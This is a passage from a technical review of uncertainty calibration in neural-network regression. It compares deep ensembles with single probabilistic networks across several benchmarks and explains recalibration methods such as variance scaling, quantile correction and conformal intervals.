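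For the QM9 ensemble, part of such a report could read, "The ENCE is 6.6% with 20 bins and 13,885 cases (95% interval 4.5–8.5%). A calibrated model would score about 2.6% with Gaussian errors and 3.8% with heavier tails. The predicted standard deviations are about 1.4 times too large for many molecules below 120 daltons."

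## What experiments show about ensembles and single networks

Combining networks should improve calibration when the members are overconfident enough, and harm it otherwise. To test this, an experiment must measure calibration for one probabilistic network and for an ensemble of the same network on the same test cases. Such experiments are rarer than the reputation of deep ensembles suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the gold standard, but their survey centres on classification. Many regression studies compare ensembles only with other kinds of model, or report only the NLL, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

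### The first benchmarks

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their method on ten tabular data sets that researchers already used to compare Bayesian neural networks. They divided most of the data sets into training and test parts in 20 different ways, the protein data in five and the song data in one. Each network had one hidden layer, with 50 units for the smaller data sets and 100 for the protein and song data, and trained for 40 epochs, or passes through the training data. An ensemble had five members. Neither side received any correction on held-out data. These are the results for seven of the data sets:

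| Data set | NLL, one network | NLL, five networks | RMSE, one network | RMSE, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.55 ± 0.36 | 2.41 ± 0.25 | 3.17 | 3.28 |
| Concrete | 3.22 ± 0.31 | 3.06 ± 0.18 | 6.08 | 6.03 |
| Energy | 1.61 ± 0.40 | 1.38 ± 0.22 | 2.11 | 2.09 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | −1.11 ± 0.04 | −1.20 ± 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Ship propulsion (Naval) | −5.65 ± 0.28 | −5.63 ± 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
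| Power plant | 2.82 ± 0.04 | 2.79 ± 0.04 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Protein | 2.87 ± 0.03 | 2.83 ± 0.02 | 4.64 | 4.71 |

The ensemble had the lower NLL on all of these datasets except ship propulsion. The difference of 0.14 for Boston means that the ensemble assigned the outcomes a probability density about 15% higher on average. The density was 26% higher for the energy data and 3% higher for the power plant data.

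The error bars overlap on every dataset except the robot arm data. Whether they overlap is weak evidence about whether the methods differ, because the bars seem to be standard deviations across the splits, and some splits are harder than others. Both methods used the same splits, so comparing them split by split would give a more sensitive test.

The ensemble was not consistently more accurate than a single network. Its RMSE was higher on the Boston, power plant, protein and yacht data sets. On the yacht data, it was 1.58, compared with 1.43 for the single network. Averaging the members' predictions can't raise the squared error above the members' average, so the single networks in this comparison probably either did better than the average member by chance or were trained slightly differently.

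If the NLL improved while the accuracy didn't, the ensemble's variances were probably better. If the constant variance in the baseline described earlier equals the mean squared error, the baseline's average NLL is 1.42 + ln(RMSE), or roughly 2.57 for the single Boston network and 3.22 for the single concrete network. The networks scored 2.55 and 3.22, so predicting a separate variance for each input barely helped them. The ensembles did better than a constant variance by about 0.2 on both data sets. A likely explanation is that a single network predicted useful differences in noise but also a few variances that were far too small, and averaging five variances removed most of those.

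Some of the gain may still come from accuracy. The RMSE mostly reflects the noisiest cases, whereas the NLL gives more weight to errors where the predicted variance is small. More accurate mean predictions for low-noise inputs could therefore lower the NLL and leave the RMSE almost unchanged.

### Song release years

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured coverage directly on only one data set, Year Prediction MSD, which involves predicting a song's release year from features of the recording. As mentioned earlier, 80% intervals based on the disagreement among five networks trained only on squared error contained 20% of the test outcomes in this data set. Intervals from five probabilistic networks combined in the usual way had close to the intended coverage at levels from 10% to 90%.

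This comparison is between two ensembles, and it shows that a learned variance works far better than disagreement among members alone. It has no curve for a single probabilistic network, so it doesn't isolate what the other four members add, though it is often taken as evidence for ensembles.

The 20% figure allows a rough estimate of how much an ensemble of probabilistic networks would gain. If errors are Gaussian, 80% intervals that cover 20% of outcomes have standard deviations about a fifth of the right size, so the variance between the networks' predictions was about 4% of the squared error. If probabilistic networks disagreed as much, combining five calibrated ones would raise the coverage of their 80% intervals only to about 82%. A single probabilistic network would probably have looked almost as good as the ensemble in the plot.

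The results on the same data also suggest that the ensemble's better NLL comes from its learned variance. Probabilistic backpropagation (a Bayesian method), dropout and the ensemble all had an RMSE of about 8.9 years. The first two had NLLs of 3.60 and 3.59, about what a constant variance would give at that RMSE, while the ensemble's NLL was 3.35.

A learned variance doesn't guarantee calibration, though. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) repeats the comparison on forest biomass in Guaviare, Colombia. Five networks trained on the NLL were much better calibrated than five trained on squared error. But the z-scores of the NLL-trained networks had a standard deviation of 1.76 instead of 1, so their errors were typically 76% larger than predicted.

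### Blood pressure from a light sensor

In the most direct recent comparison, *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) predicted blood pressure from photoplethysmography, the optical technique that smartwatches use to record the pulse. The data were ten-second recordings from surgical patients, with reference values from a sensor in an artery. The baseline was one probabilistic network trained on the Gaussian NLL with a penalty on its weights. The ensemble had five members, and the baseline appears to be one of them.

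The experiments used two architectures, a fairly simple AlexNet and a larger ResNet, and two ways of splitting the data. In one split, the 51,720 test recordings came from the same 1,293 patients as the training recordings. In the other, the 57,600 test recordings came from 144 patients not included in training. The table gives the results for systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure readings, before any recalibration. The coverage figures were calculated from the published ratios of observed to intended coverage, and a calibrated model would have 68.3% coverage.

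| Network and test patients | Coverage, one | Coverage, five | ENCE, one | ENCE, five | Mean absolute error, one (mmHg) | Mean absolute error, five (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, known patients | 65.5% | 70.0% | 10.2% | 2.5% | 10.53 | 10.25 |
| ResNet, known patients | 65.5% | 75.6% | 13.3% | 10.3% | 9.28 | 8.64 |
| AlexNet, new patients | 68.1% | 67.6% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 12.44 | 12.37 |
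| ResNet, new patients | 64.9% | 68.3% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 12.41 | 12.32 |

The ensemble was clearly better calibrated than the single network for AlexNet on known patients and for ResNet on new patients. For AlexNet on new patients, ensembling made no difference because the single network was already close to calibrated.

For ResNet on known patients, the single network was overconfident and the ensemble was underconfident by almost as much, so ensembling reduced the ENCE only from 13.3% to 10.3%. A check at the 95% level alone would miss most of the ensemble's underconfidence, because the ensemble covered 96.9% of outcomes there, compared with an intended 95.4%. The ensemble still had the better CRPS, 6.18 compared with 6.63, because its predictions were more accurate.

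The results for diastolic pressure follow the same pattern. On known patients, for example, the ENCE fell from 10.3% to 3.2% for AlexNet, but only from 13.7% to 10.6% for ResNet.

Bench and colleagues also used conformal prediction to rescale the single network's intervals according to its errors on held-out recordings. For ResNet on known patients, this lowered the single network's ENCE to between 4.9% and 7.3%, depending on the interval level they adjusted, which is better than the uncorrected ensemble's 10.3%. The adjusted network's CRPS was 6.62, hardly better than before, so the ensemble's advantage here was accuracy, which the correction could not improve.

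These results come from one ensemble per combination, and a different member could have given a better or worse baseline. Recordings from the same patient resemble each other, so 57,600 recordings from 144 patients are much weaker evidence than 57,600 independent recordings would be.

### Graph neural networks

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* compares one network with an ensemble of five in the same direct way, and repeats each experiment ten times. As described earlier, its networks barely disagree, so the comparison shows what an ensemble gains when its members make similar predictions. The coverage error in the table is twice the area between the calibration curve and the diagonal, so it is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and can't exceed 1. The study didn't use held-out data to correct either the single network or the ensemble.

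| Data | NLL, one | NLL, five | Coverage error, one | Coverage error, five | RMSE, one | RMSE, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artnetviews | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 1.113 | 1.086 |
| Chameleon (linked Wikipedia articles) | 0.868 | 0.749 | 0.137 | 0.266 | 1.215 | 1.132 |
| QM9 molecules, 5% of the data | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.568 | 0.595 | 0.384 | 0.362 |

The NLL and the RMSE improved on all three data sets, but calibration improved only on Artnetviews. On Chameleon the coverage error almost doubled.

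Whether the networks were over- or underconfident isn't reported, but it can be worked out for the molecules. The NLL is computed on targets rescaled to a standard deviation of about 1, and in those units the single network's RMSE is about 0.30. A Gaussian forecast with that error and a standard deviation of 0.86 has an NLL of 0.83 and a coverage error of 0.57, which matches both reported values. An overconfident forecast with the same NLL would have a coverage error of only about 0.37. The single network was therefore underconfident, with standard deviations nearly three times too large, and the ensemble was slightly more so.

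Chameleon was probably similar. If its members had been overconfident, combining them should have reduced the coverage error, at least at first. An increase this large suggests they were already underconfident.

Two further tests separate the effect of the mean from that of the variance. Both use the ensemble's averaged mean, but one pairs it with the variance of a randomly chosen member and the other with the average of the members' variances, which leaves out the disagreement between their means. On Artnetviews and the molecules, both versions had almost the same NLL as the full ensemble, so nearly all of the gain came from a more accurate mean. The two effects were harder to separate on Chameleon, where the members disagreed more.

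The gains were also small. The ensembles typically assigned the test outcomes about 5% higher likelihood than a single network did, compared with a gain of roughly 20% in an earlier regression benchmark from computer vision. The best of the ten single networks sometimes came close to the ensemble, and ensembles of ten networks gave practically the same results as ensembles of five.

On a fourth data set, traffic speeds on a Californian road network, the single network was badly overconfident. Its NLL was 2.51, while a constant Gaussian fitted to the training speeds scored 1.37. An ensemble of five networks only reduced the NLL to 2.39, although ensembles should help when their members are overconfident. The ensemble's RMSE was 13.6, compared with 13.5 for one network, so the networks hardly disagreed, and combining them did little to widen the predictions or improve the mean.

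The paper offers an explanation for why these networks agree. Combining information from neighbouring nodes tends to make a network's predictions change gradually along the graph. All members also fit the same training nodes. Any difference between two members is therefore close to zero at the training nodes and can grow only slowly away from them. If the members fit the training nodes exactly, this gives a bound on the variance V of the predictions across seeds, summed over all nodes:

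V ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

Here ρ is the expected roughness of a trained network's predictions, measured by the squared differences between neighbouring nodes. E_min is the least roughness of any function that fits the training nodes, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. Members can disagree strongly only if their predictions are much rougher than the training data require, or if some nodes are far from all training nodes.

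The bound depends on the predictions being smooth, which this type of network encourages but doesn't guarantee. It also can't fully explain the traffic result, because a Bayesian network of the same family reached an NLL of 1.32 on those data. Ordinary training from different random starts evidently produced less variety than the architecture allowed.

### Tabular data

Evidence from tabular data since the first benchmarks is fairly limited. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tests a single network, a deep ensemble and a BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive variant whose members share most of their weights. On the California housing data, the single network had the best calibration scores and the deep ensemble had the best NLL. On the Diabetes data, the deep ensemble and the BatchEnsemble were the best calibrated.

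The California result matches the earlier example of calibrated members, whose ensemble had a better NLL but worse calibration. It also agrees with Jordahn and colleagues, who found that networks trained on tabular data showed little of the variance collapse that affected larger models. The Diabetes result suggests that its members were more overconfident.

*Conditioning Tree-Based Diffusions and Flows for Probabilistic Tabular Regression* (2026) compares a deep ensemble with strong methods based on decision trees on eleven data sets. It has no single-network baseline, so it can show only how good an ensemble is, not what combining contributes. These are three of its rows, averaged over the data sets:

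| Method | CRPS | Coverage error at the 95% level | Average error over quantile levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 3.658 | 0.019 | 0.054 |
| Boosted trees with a diffusion model | 3.687 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Boosted trees that predict quantiles | 3.721 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The ensemble had the smallest coverage error at 95% but the largest average error over quantile levels. A method can be well calibrated in the tails and less so in the middle of the distribution, so a single coverage level can give a misleading ranking. The ensemble's lead in CRPS depends on averaging raw scores, which gives most weight to data sets whose targets have large numerical values. When each data set's CRPS was divided by the best score on that data set, the diffusion method did better, averaging 1.108 to the ensemble's 1.557.

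### Molecules, materials and simulators

Chemistry and engineering supply many tests of deep ensembles, though most of them compare the ensemble with a different kind of model.

*Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports that, across several molecular properties, the 90% intervals of five-member ensembles covered between 34% and 84% of outcomes. The 90% intervals of an evidential network, a single network that predicts a distribution over the mean and variance, covered between 41% and 81% on most of the same data. Both methods were overconfident, and the ensembles had no clear advantage over the single network.

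The ensemble's best coverage was 84%, for the acidity measure pKa, but one random seed produced much larger errors than the others. The paper suggests that this outlier improved the calibration by inflating the ensemble's variance, which brought the coverage closer to 90%. This is consistent with the 2D result, since a member with a poor mean increases the disagreement between members whatever the reason for its error.

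Better calibration also did not mean better accuracy in work on interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2025) compares a deep ensemble with two Bayesian networks. With all the training data, the ensemble predicted forces most accurately, with an RMSE of 0.373 eV/Å compared with 0.580 and 0.708 for the Bayesian networks. With a fifth of the data, it was the least accurate, at 2.644 compared with 1.654 and 1.426, but it was the only one of the three whose force predictions were well calibrated. Its members probably disagreed strongly and also made large errors, so their predicted uncertainty was about the right size.

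Yang and Yee found the opposite problem in their missile data, where larger ensembles were more underconfident. They compared the ensembles with Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over functions. Before any correction, the two-member ensemble had a smaller coverage error than the Gaussian process, the four-member ensemble had about the same error, and the eight- and 16-member ensembles had larger errors.

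Disagreement between members can't explain most of this excess variance. If it did, an ensemble of 16 would have been far more accurate than an ensemble of two, but accuracy hardly changed. The individual networks must therefore have predicted variances that were much too large, even though the data came from a deterministic simulator and contained no noise.

### How far the members' overconfidence explains the results

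The blood pressure study reports enough to test the 2D result on real networks. The calculation for AlexNet on known patients has three steps, and assumes Gaussian errors:

1. The single network's 68.3% interval covers 65.5% of outcomes, which implies a predicted variance of 0.89 times its squared error.
2. Combining five networks lowers the mean absolute error from 10.53 to 10.25. If the squared error falls by the square of that ratio, it drops to 0.95 of its former value, so the disagreement D is 0.05.
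3. The ensemble's variance is then 0.89 + 0.05 = 0.94 and its squared error is 0.95. The two almost match, and the expected coverage is 68%.

Repeating this for the other three cases gives the following:

| Network and test patients | One network's variance | D | Ensemble's expected coverage | Ensemble's observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, known patients | 0.89 | 0.05 | 68.2% | 70.0% |
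| ResNet, known patients | 0.89 | 0.13 | 72.3% | 75.6% |
| AlexNet, new patients | 0.99 | 0.01 | 68.6% | 67.6% |
| ResNet, new patients | 0.87 | 0.01 | 65.7% | 68.3% |

The calculation correctly predicts the main contrast. Single networks of both architectures were equally overconfident on known patients, but the ResNets disagreed with each other more than twice as much as the other networks did, so combining them made the predictions underconfident. For ResNet on new patients, the calculation wrongly predicts that the ensemble stays overconfident.

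The observed coverage is higher than expected in three of the four cases, for two plausible reasons. First, the baseline is one network, while the 2D result concerns the average member, which may have been less overconfident than that network. Second, averaging the variances helps in cases where a single network predicted too little variance, and this can raise coverage even if the average variance stays the same.

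The graph results fit the same explanation. On Artnetviews, the single networks' coverage error of 0.033 corresponds to a variance about 10% too small. Combining five networks reduced the squared error by about 5%, which reflects their disagreement. The variance shortfall is therefore about twice the disagreement, which is the condition for a calibrated ensemble, and the ensemble's coverage error was close to zero. The molecule networks were already underconfident, so combining them could only make their calibration worse. On the traffic data, the shortfall was large and the disagreement tiny, so the ensemble remained overconfident.

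The members' overconfidence therefore explains much of the pattern, but only when considered alongside how much they disagree. Their disagreement varies a great deal with the task, even for the same architecture. Five ResNets had a squared error about 13% lower than one ResNet on known patients, but only about 1% lower on new patients. A new patient's pulse may relate to blood pressure in a way that no training patient's did, in which case all five networks make much the same mistake.

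## Recalibrating the ensemble

Combining networks does not reliably give the right amount of uncertainty, because an ensemble's calibration depends on quantities that vary between data sets. Recalibration measures the error in the predicted uncertainty on held-out cases and corrects it without changing the networks' weights. With an ensemble, one must also choose whether to correct the members' predictions or the combined prediction.

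### One factor for every standard deviation

The simplest correction multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same factor s. Levi and colleagues choose the s that minimizes the NLL on held-out data. For Gaussian predictions on n held-out cases, the part of the total NLL that depends on s is

n log s + (1/(2s²)) Σ zᵢ²

where zᵢ = (yᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ is the z-score. (The formula printed in their paper has a wrong sign and a stray factor of ½.) The minimum is where the derivative with respect to s is zero:

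n/s − (1/s³) Σ zᵢ² = 0, so s² = (1/n) Σ zᵢ²

The best s² is the average squared error divided by predicted variance, which is the same average that serves as a calibration check. Suppose there are five held-out wind forecasts:

| Error (m/s) | Predicted standard deviation | Squared z-score | Corrected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| −2.0 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
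| −3.0 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.72 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.36 |

The squared z-scores average 1.85, so s is √1.85 = 1.36. On these five cases the correction lowers the average NLL by ½(1.85 − 1 − ln 1.85) = 0.12. It doesn't change the predicted means or the order of the cases from most to least certain.

For a deep ensemble, μ is the average of the members' means and σ² is the total variance, including the disagreement D. Multiplying each member's standard deviation by s and moving its mean to μ̄ + s(μₘ − μ̄) widens the mixture by the same factor. For the mixture, the formula for s only approximately minimizes the NLL, but trying a range of values finds the minimum quickly.

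With Gaussian errors, the fitted s has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2n), which is 7% for 100 cases and 2% for 1,000. Outliers can distort s more. If 999 squared z-scores average 1 and the thousandth is 10,000, s is 3.3, so a single bad prediction more than triples the width of every interval. Choosing s by minimizing the CRPS reduces this effect.

The held-out cases have to be new to every member. On the training data, the average squared z-score is near 1 even for an overconfident network, so fitting s there would change almost nothing. Rahaman and Thiery also found that, for classification, fitting their correction on the training set didn't improve calibration.

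Levi and colleagues tested the factor on their network for drawing boxes around objects in road scenes. They fitted s separately for each of the four box coordinates on about 6,000 images and tested it on about 1,500 others, which contained 37,000 objects. The factors were between 1.1 and 1.2, and the ENCE fell from 12.6–25.4% to 4.7–8.4%. The remaining error probably comes mostly from variances that are wrong by different amounts for different cases, which a single factor can't correct.

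### Correcting the predicted quantiles

A single factor corrects the width of the predictions but leaves their shape unchanged. Kuleshov and colleagues correct both by using the observed coverage at every level:

1. On the held-out cases, compute the calibration curve described earlier, which gives the share of outcomes at or below the predicted p-quantile for each level p.
2. Fit an increasing function R to these shares. They use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases.
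3. For a new input, replace the predicted cumulative distribution F with R(F).

Suppose the errors are Gaussian and every predicted standard deviation is 80% of the true one. Then 90.6% of outcomes fall below the predicted 95% quantile, so R(0.95) is 0.906. The corrected 95% quantile is the network's original 98.0% quantile, because R(0.980) is 0.95. R can also correct predictions that are too high or too low on average, or that have the wrong skew.

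With enough independent held-out cases from the same distribution as the future ones, this procedure gives the right overall coverage at every level, even if the original model's variances are uninformative. The shares in step 1 never decrease as p rises, so an increasing function can always fit them exactly. This is why Levi and colleagues got an almost perfect calibration curve from random standard deviations. A straight calibration curve after this correction is therefore no evidence that the predicted variances are informative.

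On the road scenes, the two corrections performed about equally well. The quantile correction gave a lower ENCE than the single factor for the boxes' positions (6.0% and 3.9%, compared with 8.3% and 4.7%) but a higher one for their width and height (12.6% and 11.2%, compared with 8.4% and 5.7%).

The form of R affects the NLL. The raw shares form a step function, which has no density. Dheur and Ben Taieb found that joining the steps with straight lines significantly raised the NLL, while a smooth curve improved calibration without raising the NLL much.

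### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction gives a coverage guarantee for any number of held-out cases, with no assumption about the shape of the errors. For a 90% interval, one version works as follows:

1. Compute the absolute z-score |y − μ|/σ for each of the n held-out cases.
2. Sort them and take the k-th smallest, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1) rounded up. Call this value q.
3. Predict the interval μ ± qσ.

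For a 90% interval with 99 held-out cases, q is the 90th smallest absolute z-score. A new case's absolute z-score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is no larger than q with 90% probability. If the predictions had been calibrated Gaussians, q would be close to 1.645. A 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out cases, because with fewer, k exceeds n and the interval has to be infinitely wide.

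The guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but next year's weather may not be exchangeable with last year's.

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* that the guarantee is also an average over the random choice of both the held-out cases and the new case. With 99 held-out cases, the coverage of a 90% interval varies from one set of cases to another by about three percentage points around 90%. The guarantee does not apply to each input separately. Azizi and colleagues cite proofs that a method guaranteeing coverage at every input, for any distribution and a finite sample, would have to predict infinitely wide intervals.

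Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) proved that the quantile correction is a case of conformal prediction if the shares in its first step are counts divided by n + 1 instead of n. It then has the same guarantee as conformal prediction at each quantile level.

### Correcting before or after combining

All of these corrections apply to a single network and to an ensemble's combined prediction. Correcting each member and then combining the results leaves the ensemble underconfident because, by the 2D identity, the ensemble's gap is 2D when the members' average gap is zero.

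Take the earlier ensemble whose members have a squared error of 1.00, a variance of 0.50 and a disagreement of 0.10:

| Procedure | Members' variance | Ensemble's variance | Ensemble's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Correct each member, then combine | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Combine, then correct | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Scale all members by one factor chosen for the ensemble | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

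Correcting the members before combining them makes the ensemble's variance 22% too large. This raises the NLL only slightly here, from 1.366 to 1.376, but the increase grows with the disagreement D. If D were 0.50, the ensemble of corrected members would have a variance of 1.50 and a squared error of 0.50, so its standard deviations would be 73% too large.

Researchers first worked this out for classification, where the usual correction is temperature scaling. It divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the predictions less confident. Rahaman and Thiery compared the possible orders in 2020. These are their results for the CIFAR-100 photographs, where the calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers:

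| Prediction | Accuracy | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Single networks, corrected | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble, uncorrected | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Ensemble of corrected networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, corrected after combining | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Correcting the networks before combining them gave the ensemble a larger calibration error than not correcting them. Rahaman and Thiery also tried using one temperature for all the networks, chosen to calibrate the combined prediction. This left the individual networks slightly overconfident and the ensemble nearly calibrated, as in the last row of the regression example.

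*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* proves that if the members and the ensemble all have the right average confidence, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its average member. The 2D identity implies the same for regression, because the members and the ensemble can both have a gap of zero only if D is zero, and then averaging the means doesn't improve accuracy.

In the paper's experiments, the order of correcting and combining mattered less when the networks needed little correction. For an old, small network on CIFAR-100, the ensemble's calibration error was 11.6% without correction, 3.2% with a separate temperature for each member and 2.2% with one temperature after combining. For each of three modern networks, the errors from the two corrections differed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

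Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested ensembles of four or eight networks on images, graphs, tables and text. They compared a separate temperature for each member with one common temperature that minimizes the ensemble's NLL. The common temperature was preferable overall. It improved calibration on the images, tables and text but could worsen it on the graphs, the smallest data set. On the images, separate temperatures improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's.

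They also applied the idea to early stopping. They trained all members until the ensemble's validation loss stopped improving, which took the members past their individual best points and lowered the ensemble's NLL and error rate. Temperature scaling then gave no significant further gain. For regression, the 2D identity suggests letting the members overfit until their predicted variance is 2D below their squared error.

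Correcting the combined prediction requires cases that no member has trained on. If each member holds out a different part of the data, as in cross-validation, no such cases exist. In Fredsgaard and Schmidt's experiments, holding out the same 1–5% of the data from every member usually worked best, because holding out more left too little data for training.

### Separate weights for noise and disagreement

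Scaling the total variance assumes that the average predicted variance and the disagreement are wrong by the same factor. A more flexible correction gives each its own weight:

variance = a × (average predicted variance) + b × D

The usual ensemble sets both weights to 1, but other values of b can be right. Using the earlier notation, with V for the variance across seeds and B for the squared error that all members share, three cases show the range if a stays at 1:

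- If the members predict exactly the noise variance and B is zero, the right b is 1/(M − 1), or 0.25 for five members, because averaging has already removed most of the seed variance from the error.
- If the members predict exactly the noise variance and B equals V, the right b for five members is 1.5.
- If the members are already calibrated on held-out data, the right b is −1, because the ensemble's squared error is smaller than their average variance by D.

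A single scaling factor can't correct variances that are too large for some inputs and too small for others. Suppose the average predicted variance is 1.2 for every input, and D is 0.05 where training data are plentiful and 0.25 where they are scarce. The ensemble's true squared errors are 1.0 and 2.0, respectively. If both kinds of input are equally common, the best single factor gives variances of 1.36 and 1.58, so the first is too large and the second too small. Multiplying the average predicted variance by a = 0.625 and D by b = 5, then adding the results, gives the correct variance for both.

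CLEAR, the method of Azizi and colleagues mentioned earlier, weights interval widths instead of variances. It has four steps:

1. Train an ensemble and use the spread of its predictions as the epistemic width.
2. Fit a model of the quantiles of the ensemble's errors and use it for the aleatoric width.
3. For each of more than 4,000 ratios between the two weights, find the smallest weights that give the intended coverage on held-out data.
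4. Keep the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, a proper score for the ends of an interval.

The main tests used ten random splits of each data set and ensembles of 100 models trained on bootstrap samples. CLEAR had the best results on 15 of the 17 data sets. Its reported 28.3% advantage in width was over a baseline that used only an aleatoric part, fitted directly to the targets. When that baseline modelled the ensemble's errors instead, its intervals were only 3% wider than CLEAR's, although its quantile loss was still 9.4% higher. Most of the gain over the first baseline therefore came from modelling the noise better rather than from adding the epistemic part.

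Azizi and colleagues also used deep ensembles for the epistemic width and a neural network that predicts quantiles for the aleatoric width. CLEAR's widths were 27.9% better than those of the deep ensembles and 13.2% better than those of the quantile network, even after conformal correction of both baselines. However, the test seems to have used only the disagreement among the ensemble members, so it doesn't show how much a second weight adds to a standard ensemble of probabilistic networks with one fitted factor. They also note that fixing one weight, or the ratio between the two, sometimes gave slightly better results than fitting both.

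The fitted weights are hard to interpret as amounts of noise and ignorance. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the epistemic part was 0.03 times the aleatoric part when the model used only two features, and 7.7 times when it used all of them. With all the features but only a fifth of the training data, it was 250 times as large. The fitted ratio there was 100, the highest value on the grid, so the aleatoric part had almost vanished. House prices surely still contain noise, so the ensemble's spread was probably accounting for it.

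Fitting two weights needs more care than fitting one. CLEAR's main version chooses the ratio and the overall scale on the same held-out cases, which weakens the conformal guarantee. Azizi and colleagues therefore also tested a version that uses separate cases for each. They warn of overfitting with fewer than about 150 held-out cases. With five members, D is very noisy at any one input, which lowers the best-fitting value of b. If D varied only by chance, the best b would be 0, leaving only a to set the level.

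*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-weight idea to classification. One constant scales each member's raw outputs, and the other scales the members' distances from their average. On text classification tasks, the method reduced the NLL by up to 15% compared with the best existing corrections, and an ensemble of five networks corrected this way could outperform one of up to 50 networks with a single temperature. The same construction works for a mixture of Gaussians, where multiplying the members' standard deviations by √a and their means' distances from μ̄ by √b gives the variance above.

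### What remains when a single network gets the same correction

Correcting a single network is far cheaper than training four more, so the ensemble should be compared with a corrected network. After scaling, the average squared z-score on the held-out data is 1 for both, and the average NLL of a Gaussian prediction becomes

NLL = 1.419 + average of log(sσ)

After correction, the model with the lower average log standard deviation therefore has the better NLL. An ensemble can have a lower average because its mean is more accurate, or because its variances follow the errors more closely from case to case. In the example above, where the squared error falls from 1.00 to 0.90, the gain in accuracy lowers NLL by 0.053 and CRPS by about 5%, even when the single network is also corrected.

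In Dheur and Ben Taieb's study of 57 tabular data sets, correcting single networks after training gave significantly better coverage across quantile levels than adding a calibration penalty during training. Correction usually gave a worse CRPS, though, partly because they had limited how much the penalty could raise the CRPS. Better calibration therefore doesn't ensure a better forecast overall. The main experiments didn't include ensembles.

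Correction also requires held-out data that could have trained the network. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024) accounted for this by letting the uncorrected network train on the calibration cases too. During training, their method computes a smooth version of R on each batch and minimizes the NLL of the corrected prediction. It then applies a final correction using held-out data. Despite having less training data, this method had a lower NLL than the uncorrected network on most of the 57 data sets, and it also did better than correction after ordinary training. It nearly doubled the time per batch, but this is still much less than the time needed to train five networks.

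Kuleshov and colleagues compared a corrected network with a deep ensemble of five networks on eight small data sets, but they corrected only the single network, which used dropout to estimate its uncertainty. They fitted the correction on the training data because they saw no significant overfitting. The corrected network had lower calibration error on all eight data sets, for example 0.017 compared with 0.242 on car data. The ensemble had lower percentage error on seven and slightly higher error on the eighth, the wine data (0.099 compared with 0.097). In a simulated grocery store that ordered stock according to each model's sales forecasts, the corrected network earned $61,690 and the ensemble $60,894. These results show that a corrected single network can be better calibrated than an uncorrected ensemble, but not how it would compare with a corrected one.

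The blood pressure results allow a rough estimate of how a corrected ensemble would compare with a corrected single network. For the ResNet on known patients, the uncorrected ensemble's CRPS was about 7% lower than the conformally corrected single network's. Correcting the ensemble too would probably widen the gap slightly. On new patients, the ensembles' mean absolute error was less than 1% lower than a single network's, so a corrected single network would probably do almost as well as a corrected ensemble.

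In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 results, which include both corrections, the single networks had a calibration error of 2.1%, compared with 3.4% for the ensemble, but the ensemble was still much better in accuracy and NLL. The same pattern is likely in regression when the members disagree substantially. If they barely disagree, as the graph networks did, ensembling can improve accuracy only a little, and correcting one network is a better use of computation.

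## Calibration on data unlike the training data

A correction fitted on held-out data helps only if future cases resemble those data, and often they don't. A hospital may admit different patients, or a ship may sail faster than any in the training set. People often choose deep ensembles because the members should disagree more where training data are absent, which would widen the ensemble's intervals for unfamiliar inputs. A single network's intervals need not widen for such inputs.

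A difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on is called a distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome stays the same. In a conditional shift, the relationship itself changes, for example because a sensor ages. An ensemble's variance depends only on the inputs, so it can't reflect a conditional shift when the inputs still resemble the training data.

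### A cubic curve with 20 points

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues illustrated the claim with 20 training points from y = x³ + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. They plotted the predicted mean with a band of three standard deviations on each side for four models:

- five networks trained on squared error, with their disagreement as the whole variance
- one probabilistic network
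- one probabilistic network with adversarial training
- an ensemble of five networks

They concluded that learning the variance improved the predicted uncertainty, and that the ensemble improved it further, especially far from the training points.

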